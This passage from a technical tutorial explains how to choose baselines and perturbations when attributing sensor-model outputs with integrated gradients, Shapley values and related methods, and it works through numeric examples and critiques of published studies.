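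Sensible step sizes include the sensor's measurement error, its usual change from one time step to the next, its standard deviation, and the distance to a normal operating value. Very small steps cause rounding problems. In single precision, a step of 0.00001 in the saturated alarm changes the output by less than the computer can represent, so the computed slope is zero or rounding error. Very large steps in a single reading can produce an unrealistic input, and the model's output there may have little to do with how it behaves on real data.

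The test takes one run per step, so checking all 10,000 readings of a large window with four step sizes in both directions would take 80,000 runs. A sample is usually enough. Checking fifty of the brightest cells and fifty randomly chosen dark ones takes 801 runs, including one for the unchanged window. The sample includes dark cells because saturated readings have gradients near zero and appear dark, so checking only the bright cells would miss them.

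Changing one reading at a time will still miss two of the problems described earlier. For sensors that can stand in for each other, such as the two thermometers, the user has to change them together. For long lags, the user should shift a whole block of old readings and compare the change in output with the sum of each gradient times its shift. In the linear memory, lowering all the readings between 20 and 49 steps old by one unit lowers the output by 1.16, which matches the sum exactly. If shifting the block has a much larger effect than the sum, the gradients understate how much the output depends on those readings. If neither the block nor the gradients show any effect, the model isn't using that part of the window, and the user should then check whether this makes its forecasts worse.

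The same steps help to distinguish harmless wobble from instability in the model. A step of 0.0015 never changes the wobbly function's output by more than about 0.015, but it can move the chaotic forecast across its whole range. If 0.0015 is within the sensor's measurement error, the wobbly model's forecast is safe to use despite its speckled map, but the chaotic model's forecast is not.

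## Integrated gradients: choosing the baseline and the path

The finite-step test changes one reading or one block of readings at a time and holds the rest of the window fixed. Integrated gradients also changes readings by realistic amounts, but it changes them all together, along a straight path from a baseline series to the recorded window, and averages the gradient along that path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method for image, text and chemistry models. The user has to choose the baseline and decide whether a straight path is sensible, and both decisions can change which sensors look important.

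### From slopes to contributions

For a window x and a baseline x′, the score of sensor d at time t is

IG(t,d) = (x(t,d) − x′(t,d)) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x(t,d), evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

The model receives the baseline at α = 0, the recorded window at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The score is an input's contribution to the difference between the model's outputs for the baseline and the recorded window.

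In the saturated alarm example, p = s(4(x − 1)), the reading is 3 and the baseline is 0. The slope is 0.07 at the baseline, rises to 1 at x = 1, and falls to 0.0013 at x = 3. Its average over the path is 0.327, so integrated gradients attributes 3 × 0.327 = 0.98 to the reading. This is exactly the drop in probability when the reading falls to zero, whereas gradient times input gave 0.004.

Software approximates the average with a sum over m evenly spaced points. For this alarm, two points give 0.63 and ten give 0.97. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model. Each point requires one gradient computation, so a map with m points takes as much computation as m saliency maps.

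The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the chain rule. When α grows by a small amount, each reading changes slightly, and the output changes by the sum of each partial derivative times the change in that reading. Adding up these output changes along the path gives f(x) − f(x′), and adding up only the terms for one reading gives that reading's score.

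Completeness means the scores should sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this and adding points along the path if the two disagree. More points will not help if the output jumps. If an alarm switches from 0 to 1 at a hard threshold, its slope is zero on both sides, so the reading gets a score of zero even though the output changed by 1. The proof of completeness requires a continuous function, so it doesn't cover a forecaster with hard gates. The check also can't detect a poor baseline, because the scores sum to the difference in output whichever baseline is used.

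Integrated gradients also handles saturation inside a network. For the score 10 tanh(v) + 0.5u, with vibration v = 5 and temperature u = 2, it assigns 10 to vibration and 1 to temperature, whereas the gradient ranks temperature first. If a model caps the sum of two thermometer readings at 1 and both readings are 1, the output rises along the path from zero until each reading reaches 0.5, then stays flat. Each thermometer gets an attribution of 0.5, even though setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged.

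For a two-class alarm, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p). In a saliency map, this factor is the same for every reading, so choosing between the probability and the log-odds changes only the map's brightness. In integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path and gives most weight to the part where the alarm switches on. If the log-odds are a nonlinear function of the readings, the two choices can therefore rank the readings differently.

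### Who gets credit for an interaction?

Integrated gradients measures the effect, per unit of change, of a very small intervention on one reading in each of the blended windows. It averages these effects and multiplies the average by that reading's distance from the baseline. This gives the score a clear causal meaning, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the method perhaps the closest of the existing ones to capturing causal influence. But the score is generally not the effect of any single change an engineer could make, because the other readings also change from one blended window to the next.

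A product of two inputs, f = ab, is the simplest case where this matters. A heat meter computes such a product when it multiplies water flow by temperature difference. Let the baseline be (2, 2) and the input (3, 5). The derivative with respect to a is b, which averages 3.5 along the path, and a increases by 1, so the attribution to a is 3.5. The derivative with respect to b is a, which averages 2.5, and b increases by 3, so the attribution to b is 7.5. The two attributions sum to 11, the difference between f = 15 at the input and f = 4 at the baseline. For the input (3, 100), the same calculation gives 51 for a and 245 for b.

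Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this misleading. Input a is 2 in the baseline and 3 in both windows, yet its credit rises from 3.5 to 51 just because b is larger. They argue that the whole change comes from b. (They print 50.951 and 244.951, which is what a sum over 1,000 points gives if it includes the baseline and leaves out the input. The total falls short of the true difference by 0.098.)

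The main reply is that some of the output belongs to neither input alone:

ab − 4 = 2(a − 2) + 2(b − 2) + (a − 2)(b − 2)

For the input (3, 100), the three terms are 2, 196 and 98. The third is nonzero only because both inputs differ from the baseline. Integrated gradients splits it equally, so a receives 2 + 49 = 51 and b receives 196 + 49 = 245. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) derives the general rule that each input receives a share of an interaction term in proportion to its power in that term. For example, a receives two thirds of a term containing (a − 2)² times (b − 2).

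Other divisions are just as complete. If a moves first and b second, a gets 2 and b gets 294. If b moves first, a gets 100 and b gets 196. Paths between these extremes can give a any value from 2 to 100. An advantage of the straight line, as Sundararajan and colleagues prove, is that no other single path always gives equal credit to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have the same values. This doesn't decide the choice of method, because averages over several paths can also treat such inputs equally. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output of 1. Shapley values, which average over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to recorded value, give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

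Chattopadhyay and colleagues' objection does identify a real mistake, which is to explain the change between two windows by subtracting their attribution maps. The output rises by 285 from (3, 5) to (3, 100), and subtraction assigns 47.5 of that to a, which did not change. Using the first window as the baseline for the second corrects this, giving a exactly 0 and b 95 × 3 = 285. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own measure, the average causal effect, avoids the problem by averaging over b, so a = 3 has the same effect in both windows. The effects then no longer add up to the difference in output, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues don't consider that necessary for a measure of causal strength.

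An engineer who suspects a strong interaction can measure it with two extra runs of the model. Resetting only a to 2 lowers the output from 300 to 200, and resetting only b to 2 lowers it from 300 to 6. These drops total 394, but resetting both inputs lowers the output by 296, so the interaction is the difference, 98.

### One climate network, four baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, measured how much the baseline matters for a real regression task. They used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. A small network took a 10,512-cell map of one year's surface temperature and estimated the global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. To do this well, the network has to separate the warming that the simulations share from the natural variability of each one. Its average error on ten held-out simulations was 0.068°C.

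They then explained a single output, the estimate of 15.4°C for 2022 in one simulation, relative to four baselines.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Total to divide | Where the scores are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
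| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

When the baseline is the 1850–1880 average, the map shows which regions made the network's estimate for 2022 warmer than for the late nineteenth century. When the baseline is the 2070–2100 average, the map shows which regions made the 2022 estimate cooler than for the end of this century. The regions are much the same, but the signs are mostly reversed. In 2025 there was a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific. This pattern doesn't appear in the third map, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore El Niño as natural variability.

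The zero-baseline map differs most from the others. The Himalayas are prominent in two of the other maps but not in this one, and much of the deep tropics is bright only in this one. Mamalakis and colleagues take this map as evidence that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0°C. But they also describe the task as close to linear, and in a linear model each score is a weight times the distance from the baseline. A simpler explanation is therefore that tropical cells score highly, even with modest weights, because they are 25 to 30 degrees from zero.

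Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. Changing the baseline therefore mattered much more than changing the method. Anyone who compares two methods using different baselines can easily mistake the effect of the baseline for the effect of the method.

Mamalakis and colleagues think classifiers need only one baseline, a neutral one, because the classes already provide the contrast. This works better for photographs than for machine data, because an engineer may want to compare a pump's readings during an alarm with its readings an hour earlier, or with those of a healthy pump under the same load. These comparisons can point to different sensors.

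### Zero, the mean or the usual value for the time of day

Zero is a good baseline when it describes a real condition. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses it for pressure sensors on an airfoil, where a pressure coefficient of zero represents an airfoil with no aerodynamic load or vibration. The attribution map then shows which parts of the loading produced the classifier's output. The paper also tests a baseline that replaces each sensor's signal with its mean over the sample. This baseline removes the fluctuations but keeps the differences in level between sensors, so the map shows which fluctuations affected the output. A sensor with a steady but abnormal pressure would score zero because its signal equals its mean.

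The training mean, which is zero for standardised readings, is instead a suitable baseline for explaining why this output differs from the output for average conditions. Higgs and colleagues warn that a model trained on realistic states may behave oddly at an average state that never occurs.

For data with a daily or yearly cycle, the mean for the same hour and season is usually a more informative baseline. Suppose the input to a building's cooling model is an outdoor temperature of 28°C on a July afternoon. If the baseline is a yearly mean of 10°C, the temperature attribution covers a difference of 18 degrees, most of which is due to the season. If the baseline is a July afternoon mean of 25°C, it covers a difference of 3 degrees, and the attribution map shows why the cooling load is higher than usual for the time of year. Higgs and colleagues suggest this kind of baseline, a daily climatology,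 for weather models. They also suggest a reference forecast or another ensemble member, which is a run of the same forecast from slightly different starting conditions. These two baselines suit a forecaster who wants to know why two runs differ.

The baseline can also be random noise. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, uses both a zero baseline, which represents no signal, and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. The noise keeps these statistics but lacks the recordings' temporal structure, so it is useful for examining which rhythms or waveforms the classifier relied on. Random peaks in a single noise series can show up in the attribution map, so it's better to average the attributions over several series.

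Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero output and contains no signal. They note that a near-zero output is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can make its score for "elephant" zero. If that picture were used as the baseline, the attribution map would include artefacts from it.

The choice of baseline affects test scores as well as interpretation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that integrated gradients, tested on 500 photographs, scored 0.16 with a zero baseline, 0.27 with a mean image and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph, where higher is better. The scores of the paper's own method, which follows a different path, varied by only 0.03 across the three baselines. That stability is useful if all three are stand-ins for "no information", but less useful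 if the baselines are chosen to answer different questions, because the maps should then differ.

### Many real series as baselines

Instead of inventing a neutral series, one can compare the window with many real ones. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this expected gradients:

EG(t,d) = average over x′ and α of (x(t,d) − x′(t,d)) × ∂f/∂x(t,d), evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′)

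Each draw consists of a series x′ chosen at random from the data and a random α between 0 and 1. The scores add up to the output for this window minus the average output over the reference series, so they explain why this output differs from the average. Using the mean series as the baseline gives the same scores for a linear model, but can give very different ones for a nonlinear model.

Suppose the reading in the saturated alarm comes from a valve that is shut half the time, giving a reading of 0, and open half the time, giving a reading of 3. The mean reading, 1.5, never occurs, and the alarm probability at 1.5 is already 0.88. With the mean as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes only 0.12 to a reading of 3. Expected gradients uses the two readings that do occur as baselines and averages the results, 0.98 from a baseline of 0 and 0 from a baseline of 3, to get 0.49.

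Expected gradients needs many draws to give precise scores. In the valve example, a single draw has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so an average over 100 draws is uncertain by about 0.09 and the scores add up only approximately. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough when they used the scores to guide a network's training, because the errors average out over many steps. The errors in a map of one window don't average out this way.

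In a benchmark on synthetic data, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, with a very small reported p-value. The p-value assumes 18 independent comparisons, but the measures overlap and use the same data. The margins were also small. On one typical measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, integrated gradients 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. The result is good evidence against plain gradients but little evidence for choosing between the other two.

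*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for giving every baseline equal weight, regardless of its relevance to the input. With a year of weather data, for example, expected gradients compares a July afternoon mostly with nights and other seasons. The paper proposes unequal weights instead. For sensor data, drawing baselines only from the same season, hour and operating mode as the input is often enough, and also makes the comparison easy to state. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a similar choice in particle physics, where averaging over baselines from background events gave more meaningful maps than a zero baseline.

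### Lining up a normal cycle

For periodic signals such as heartbeats, engine strokes and tides, a normal cycle is a natural baseline, but it can start at a different phase from the recorded window. Suppose a model sums the squares of a vibration signal over one full cycle, so its output doesn't depend on where the cycle starts. If the recorded signal is sin θ and the baseline is the same vibration shifted by a quarter of a cycle, cos θ, the two outputs are equal, but integrated gradients gives each reading a score of sin²θ − cos²θ. These scores range from −1 to 1 and sum to zero. If the baseline were in phase with the signal, every score would be zero.

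In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) reject a zero baseline for heart recordings because no heart produces a recording that is zero throughout, and because cardiologists judge a recording by how it departs from a normal one. They instead use a recording made while the person was sitting. They try shifting this baseline by up to one heartbeat. For each shift, they multiply it point by point with the recording they want to explain and add up the products. They keep the shift whose total is largest in absolute value, then apply integrated gradients as usual.

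Getnet and colleagues tried the method on a network that used three heart signals to recognise which of seven activities, from sitting to running, a person was doing. The data came from 54 people, and the network was 98.5% accurate. To make the maps readable, they divided each heartbeat into four equal parts and combined the scores within each part. The parts around the P and T waves, two low bumps before and after the main spike, almost always scored highest. The spike, called the QRS complex, scored low. They find this plausible because exercise changes the P and T waves a lot and the spike very little.

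The alignment may also have contributed to this result. The spike is the tallest part of the signal, so the best shift tends to put one spike on top of another. The signal is then close to the baseline at the spike, and the score is proportional to the distance between them. Getnet and colleagues illustrate how misalignment affects the scores but do not measure how much their alignment improves the maps, so it is unclear how much of the pattern comes from the network. Shifting also doesn't correct for differences in heart rate. Beats are 0.86 seconds apart at 70 beats a minute and 0.4 seconds apart at 150, so if the first pair of spikes lines up, the next pair will not. Similarly, for machines that change speed, the baseline should come from a cycle at a similar speed. Another way to get a realistic baseline is to search for the normal window closest to the one that raised the alarm.

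### What the model receives along the path

Even with a good baseline, the inputs along the path can be unrealistic. The midpoint between two heartbeat recordings that are out of step has two half-height spikes per beat, as if the heart were beating twice as fast. The midpoint between a running pump and the same pump switched off has half the current and half the speed, a state that might never occur. The gradients at these points are correct for the model, but the model was not trained on such windows, and integrated gradients gives these gradients the same weight as any others in the average.

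Jang and colleagues point out another weakness of the usual zero baseline: its path scales the whole series by the same factor. Halfway along the path, readings of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which still rise steadily. The obvious way to test whether an alarm model depends on a steady rise is to change the middle reading so that it breaks the pattern, but the path never includes such a window.

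Their method, TIMING, holds parts of the series at their recorded values while the rest scales down to zero. Let M be a table of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each reading to be scaled and a 0 for each reading to be kept. For a reading that is scaled, the score for one table is

MaskingIG(t,d) = x(t,d) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x(t,d), evaluated at the window where scaled readings are multiplied by α and kept readings are unchanged

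TIMING averages this score over many random tables, counting only the tables in which the reading was scaled. Jang and colleagues keep whole segments of a sensor's record, because isolated points preserve little of its temporal structure. Their efficient version draws a new table at every point on the path instead of running the whole method once per table:

1. Multiply the whole window by α.
2. Draw n segments, each from a random sensor with a random length and starting time, and restore their recorded values.
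3. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability, and set it to zero in the restored segments.
4. Repeat for values of α from 0 towards 1, adding up the gradients.
5. Divide each reading's total by the number of times that reading was scaled, and multiply by its recorded value.

Step 5 should count a reading as kept only once, even if two segments cover it. The published pseudocode counts such a reading twice, which would make the divisor too small. By default, the method draws 50 segments of 10 to 48 time steps. For hospital records with 48 time steps and 32 variables, this keeps more than half of the readings at each point. The method computes the same number of gradients as ordinary integrated gradients.

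The product f = ab shows what the averaging does. At (3, 5) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each input 7.5. If b stays at 5 while a is scaled down, a gets the full 15. If b is equally likely to be held at 5 or scaled down with a, then a gets the average of 7.5 and 15, which is 11.25. The same calculation gives b 11.25, so the total is 22.5, although the output changed by only 15.

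TIMING therefore gives up completeness, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge as a trade-off for examining each reading in several contexts. It keeps two other properties of integrated gradients. If the window and the baseline differ in only one reading and the outputs differ, that reading gets a nonzero score, because keeping the other readings fixed changes nothing. Two models that always give the same outputs also get the same scores, even if they are built differently.

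As TIMING keeps more readings, each score gets closer to the effect on the model's output of setting that reading alone to zero. If it keeps every other reading, the score equals that effect. TIMING therefore falls between integrated gradients and removing readings one at a time. The number and length of the segments determine where it falls, so a caption should state both.

Keeping segments holds the windows closer to the recorded one but makes them unrealistic in new ways. A sensor's value can jump at the edge of a segment, and one thermometer can keep its recorded value while a neighbouring thermometer's value falls towards zero. Jang and colleagues report better test scores than for integrated gradients but do not measure how realistic the windows are.

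### Choosing and reporting a baseline

The following procedure works for most sensor networks.

1. Write the question in the form "why is the output this rather than that?" If "that" is yesterday's forecast, the baseline is yesterday's window. If it is normal operation, the baseline is a set of normal windows. If nobody can say what "that" is, a contribution map isn't the right tool, and a saliency map or a finite-step test may be.
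2. Prefer recorded series to invented ones, and match them for season, hour, load and phase. Write down the baseline in physical units as well as after preprocessing, so that a default of zero doesn't stand for something unintended.
3. Run the model on the baseline. A "healthy" window with a fault probability of 0.4 leaves at most 0.6 for the map to explain.
4. Plot the output along the path. A sharp jump calls for more points or reveals a hard threshold. If the output rises well above both ends before coming back down, large positive and negative scores may be cancelling, and a closer baseline will usually help.
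5. Add points until the scores match the difference in outputs to within a stated tolerance. For expected gradients, also repeat the calculation with new random draws. For TIMING, where the sum proves nothing, compare maps from different random segments.
6. Repeat the map with several baselines that fit the same question, such as ten normal days instead of one. Report only the sensors that stay near the top as findings. A map for a different question should go in a separate figure.

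A caption for a pump alarm might then read: "The scores show contributions to a fault probability of 0.97, relative to 0.02 for the same pump at the same load and hour the day before. They come from integrated gradients with 200 points on a straight path, and they add up to 0.94, while the difference in probability is 0.95. The same three sensors rank highest when nine of ten other normal days serve as the baseline."

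## Testing a map by changing the inputs

To find the effect of a particular change to the inputs, an engineer has to make that change and run the model again. This needs no gradients, so it also works for alarms with hard thresholds and for models that a supplier lets customers query but not inspect. It is hard to decide what to replace a reading with and what else to hold fixed.

### Running the test

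1. Choose what to change: one reading, a stretch of one sensor's record, or several sensors together.
2. Choose the replacement values.
3. Insert them into the recorded window, recompute any inputs that the software derives from them, and run the model. The effect is the new output minus the recorded one.
4. If the replacement is random, repeat with new draws and average. To describe the model's general behaviour and not just one alarm, repeat over many recorded windows too.

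Suppose a pump alarm gives a fault probability of 0.97, and an engineer replaces the last hour of vibration readings with the same hour from each of 50 normal days. The average probability falls to 0.40, an effect of −0.57. But 30 of the replacements might give 0.05 and the other 20 might give 0.925. The alarm would then clear in 30 of the 50 cases, which you couldn't tell from the average.

Removing several readings at once can hide effects too. If one reading raises the probability by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both may leave it unchanged. Jang and colleagues therefore remove readings one after another and add up the absolute changes when they score attribution methods.

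One can also average over the other inputs within a single window. *TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) multiplies the window by many random masks of ones and zeros, and scores each reading by the classifier's average output over the masks that kept it. The scores depend on how much the masks remove, so the method combines masks of several densities and segment lengths.

### What to put in place of a reading

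Suppose the predicted load in the building-cooling example rises by 2 kilowatts per degree of outdoor temperature, and the sensor again reads 28°C on a July afternoon. Replacing the reading with 0°C lowers the predicted load by 56 kilowatts. Replacing it with the yearly mean of 10°C lowers the load by 36 kilowatts. Values drawn at random from the year's record also lower it by 36 kilowatts on average, but a value from a cold January night lowers it by far more, and one from a heatwave raises it. The usual July afternoon value of 25°C lowers it by 6 kilowatts. A value of 27.9°C, predicted by a second model from the preceding readings, lowers it by only 0.2 kilowatts.

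All five figures are correct. The first compares today with a freezing day, and the last measures how much the latest reading added to what the earlier ones implied. A small effect under the last kind of replacement means that the latest reading was predictable from the earlier ones, but temperature may still be important to the model.

For a nonlinear model, the range of the random draws also matters. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) compared replacements drawn evenly from a fixed range with replacements drawn from each sensor's recorded values. The test data contained spikes, and only one spike in each series determined the correct label. On a scale where 1 means that the method always ranks that spike first, recorded values scored 0.93 and the fixed range scored 0.89. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung,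 Rooke and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison and reported 0.94 for recorded values and 0.19 for the fixed range, which varied widely between training runs. Recorded values are the safer choice, though the size of the advantage is unclear.

Sampling each sensor's value separately can still produce a combination that never occurs, such as full pump current and no flow. Researchers disagree about whether this invalidates the result. Three time-series methods are designed to keep the replacement values plausible.

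FIT, the method of Tonekaboni and colleagues, scores a reading by keeping it and replacing the other sensors' readings at that time step. A generator trained on the same data draws the replacements, given the past and the kept reading. FIT first measures how far the actual readings at that time step together moved the predicted probabilities. It then subtracts the distance between the full prediction and the prediction made when only the scored reading is known from that time step. A reading therefore scores highly if it alone is enough to reproduce the change.

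WinIT, a method by Leung and colleagues, replaces a stretch of one sensor's readings with generated values. If replacing the readings from 14:00 onwards changes a later prediction by 0.6, and replacing those from 14:01 onwards changes it by 0.1, the 14:00 reading gets the difference, 0.5. WinIT averages these scores over predictions at several later times. Its generator uses only readings from before the replaced stretch, so it can produce a steady temperature for one thermometer while the one beside it records the heat of a fire.

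*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) describes Dynamask, which gives each reading a weight between 0 and 1 and blends the reading with a moving average or a blurred copy of its own series. A weight of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the smoothed value. An optimiser adjusts the weights so that the prediction changes as little as possible while only a chosen fraction of them stay near 1. Since the smoothed value has the same local level as the original, Dynamask is good at finding spikes and sudden rises, but it can miss a sensor that is steadily too high throughout the window, because the replacement is also too high.

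*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers these three methods the closest to replacing inputs with realistic values. However, it describes FIT as replacing the reading being scored, when FIT replaces the other readings.

Even with plausible replacements, a test can miss an important reading if it measures the effect at the wrong time. In one of Leung and colleagues' datasets, the label changed two time steps after the decisive spike. FIT compares predictions only at the time of the reading, and its score fell from 0.80 without the delay to 0.002 with it. WinIT scored 0.996 with the delay. Integrated gradients, a gradient method, also beat FIT, scoring 0.42. On average it ranked the decisive spike about third among 240 readings, although it also highlighted later spikes that had no bearing on the label.

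### Two sensors that can stand in for each other

Suppose two thermometers sit on the same bearing, and an alarm model uses the higher of the two readings:

p = s(4(max(x₁, x₂) − 1))

where s is the logistic function, as in the saturated alarm. Today x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2.9, and the baseline is zero for both. The alarm probability is 0.9997, and it would be 0.018 at the baseline.

| Measure | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
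|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0013 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.98 | 0 |
| Drop when only this sensor goes to zero | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Rise from the baseline when only this sensor is restored | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shapley value | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Setting both sensors to zero lowers the probability by 0.98. Integrated gradients attributes this whole drop to sensor 1 because x₁ is the larger reading at every point on the straight path, which makes the slope with respect to x₂ zero. If x₂ were 3.1 instead of 2.9, a difference well within the error of many thermometers, integrated gradients would attribute the whole drop to sensor 2.

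*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the average change a sensor makes when sensors are added in random order. Here, sensors not yet added stay at their baseline values, a version *Why Groups Matter* (2024) calls baseline Shapley. Sensor 1 raises the probability by 0.9817 if added first but only 0.0002 if added second, for an average of 0.49. Sensor 2 also averages 0.49. The values add up to the total change, and they barely change when x₂ rises from 2.9 to 3.1.

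But no single change to one sensor has an effect of 0.49. The Shapley value also depends on how many redundant sensors there are. With a third thermometer reading 2.8, each sensor's value would be about 0.33, although the first two would respond to heat as before.

Shapley values are also slow to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that restoring the inputs in even one order takes one model run per input, and that many of the resulting combinations may be unlike anything in the training data. For 10,000 readings, 200 random orders would take about two million runs. Grouping the readings by sensor, with 50 sensors, reduces this to about 10,000 runs, but the result no longer shows when a sensor mattered.

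The measures disagree because the model's behaviour here takes more than two numbers to describe. The four combinations of recorded and baseline values give outputs of 0.9997 (both recorded), 0.9997 (sensor 1 only), 0.9995 (sensor 2 only) and 0.018 (neither). That makes three differences from the baseline output, but a map has only two cells. With 50 sensors there are about 10¹⁵ differences and 50 cells. In a linear model, one number per sensor is enough, because each sensor's effect is the same whatever the others read. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that for a linear model with a zero baseline, removing one input at a time, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all agree.

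So the choice of test should depend on how someone plans to use the result. An operator who wants to know whether the alarm still works without sensor 1 needs the drop of 0.0002. An engineer deciding whether sensor 2 could run the alarm alone needs the rise of 0.98. An investigator asking whether the alarm depends on bearing temperature at all has to change both sensors together.

Mask methods involve the same choice. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) distinguishes a preservation game, which hides as much as possible while keeping the prediction, from a deletion game, which hides as little as possible while changing it. For this alarm, the preservation game needs to keep only one thermometer, but the deletion game has to hide both. Dynamask normally uses the preservation game, so its map could show a working spare thermometer as unimportant.

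### Averaging over the other inputs

The average causal effect that Chattopadhyay and colleagues prefer to gradients averages over the other inputs. For setting input i to α, it is

ACE(α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − average over α′ of E[y | do(xᵢ = α′)]

The first term is the mean output when input i is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The second term is the average of the first over the input's range, with all values weighted equally unless the user has reason to weight them differently. For y = ab, suppose b averages 5 in the data and a ranges from 0 to 10. Setting a to 3 gives a mean output of 15, and the average over the range is 25, so the effect is 15 − 25 = −10.

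Averaging can cancel out effects. If b is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the mean of ab is zero for every value of a, so the average causal effect of a is zero even though changing a changes the output in every window. An average effect near zero is therefore not enough reason to drop a sensor without checking the individual effects.

To save computation, Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the model near the average input with a second-order Taylor expansion instead of running it on every record. The expansion needs only the means and covariances of the inputs. They then fit a polynomial to the results for several values of α. The Taylor approximation can be badly wrong for alarms. If the reading x in p = s(4(x − 1)) is 0 half the time and 3 the other half, the true average probability is 0.51, but the approximation gives −0.56. Averaging the model's actual output over a few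 hundred recorded windows avoids the problem.

When a recurrent model takes its own outputs as later inputs, the original means and covariances no longer apply after a reading is changed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compute new ones from simulated sequences. They take each training sequence up to the chosen time, set the reading at that time to α, run the network, append its output as the next input, and repeat until the time of interest. Testing 20 values of α at each of 100 readings with 1,000 training sequences requires two million simulated sequences.

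To limit computation, they look back only as far as the output's derivative with respect to earlier inputs is nonzero. This brings back a weakness of gradients, because the derivative for a saturated reading can round to zero and exclude that reading even when it matters.

### A small recurrent network and a slippery runway

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers were close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around zero. They trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to tell the classes apart, and it reached 98.94% accuracy. They then replaced each of the first three inputs in turn with noise around zero and counted how many of a million predictions changed.

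| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| Predictions changed, per million | 1,956 | 9 | 0 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the GRU never used the third input, and that correlations between the inputs made integrated gradients inaccurate. The zero in the last row supports the score that their method, average causal effect, gives input 3. However, their method ranks input 2 above input 1, even though replacing input 1 changed over 200 times as many predictions as replacing input 2. Integrated gradients ranks these two inputs in the same order as the counts.

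The claim about the third input is also too strong. Integrated gradients always gives zero to an input that the model's output does not depend on, so a score of 0.2 means that the GRU responds to input 3 somewhere along the path. A likely explanation is that the first two inputs normally determine the class, while the third matters when those two are weaker, as they are partway along a path from zero. The counts can't rule this out because they include only changes of class, not a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.79, for example. And since all three inputs carry the same information, replacing one at a time can hide its effect, because the other two still supply that information. A better test would be to replace inputs 1 and 3 together and compare the result with replacing input 1 alone.

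The flight-data experiment, which used an LSTM that looked back about 20 seconds, is weaker evidence because it rests on one anomalous landing on a slippery runway and the map's agreement with the flight data report. The contrast with a normal flight may have little to do with the network. In a linear model, the average causal effect is a weight times the reading's distance from the middle of its range, and an anomalous landing has extreme readings almost by definition. Those readings would stand out in nearly any model that responds to acceleration. A more convincing test would replace the roll readings in that landing with those from a normal one, rerun the network, and do the same for many other anomalous flights.

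### When the gradient is enough

An input's contribution is a poor guide to how the forecast would change if that input changed. Suppose a greenhouse model forecasts growth as x(4 − x), where x is the amount of water. At x = 3 the forecast is 3, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attributes all of it to water. But the slope there is −2, so more water would lower the forecast. At x = 4 water's contribution is zero, but the slope is −4.

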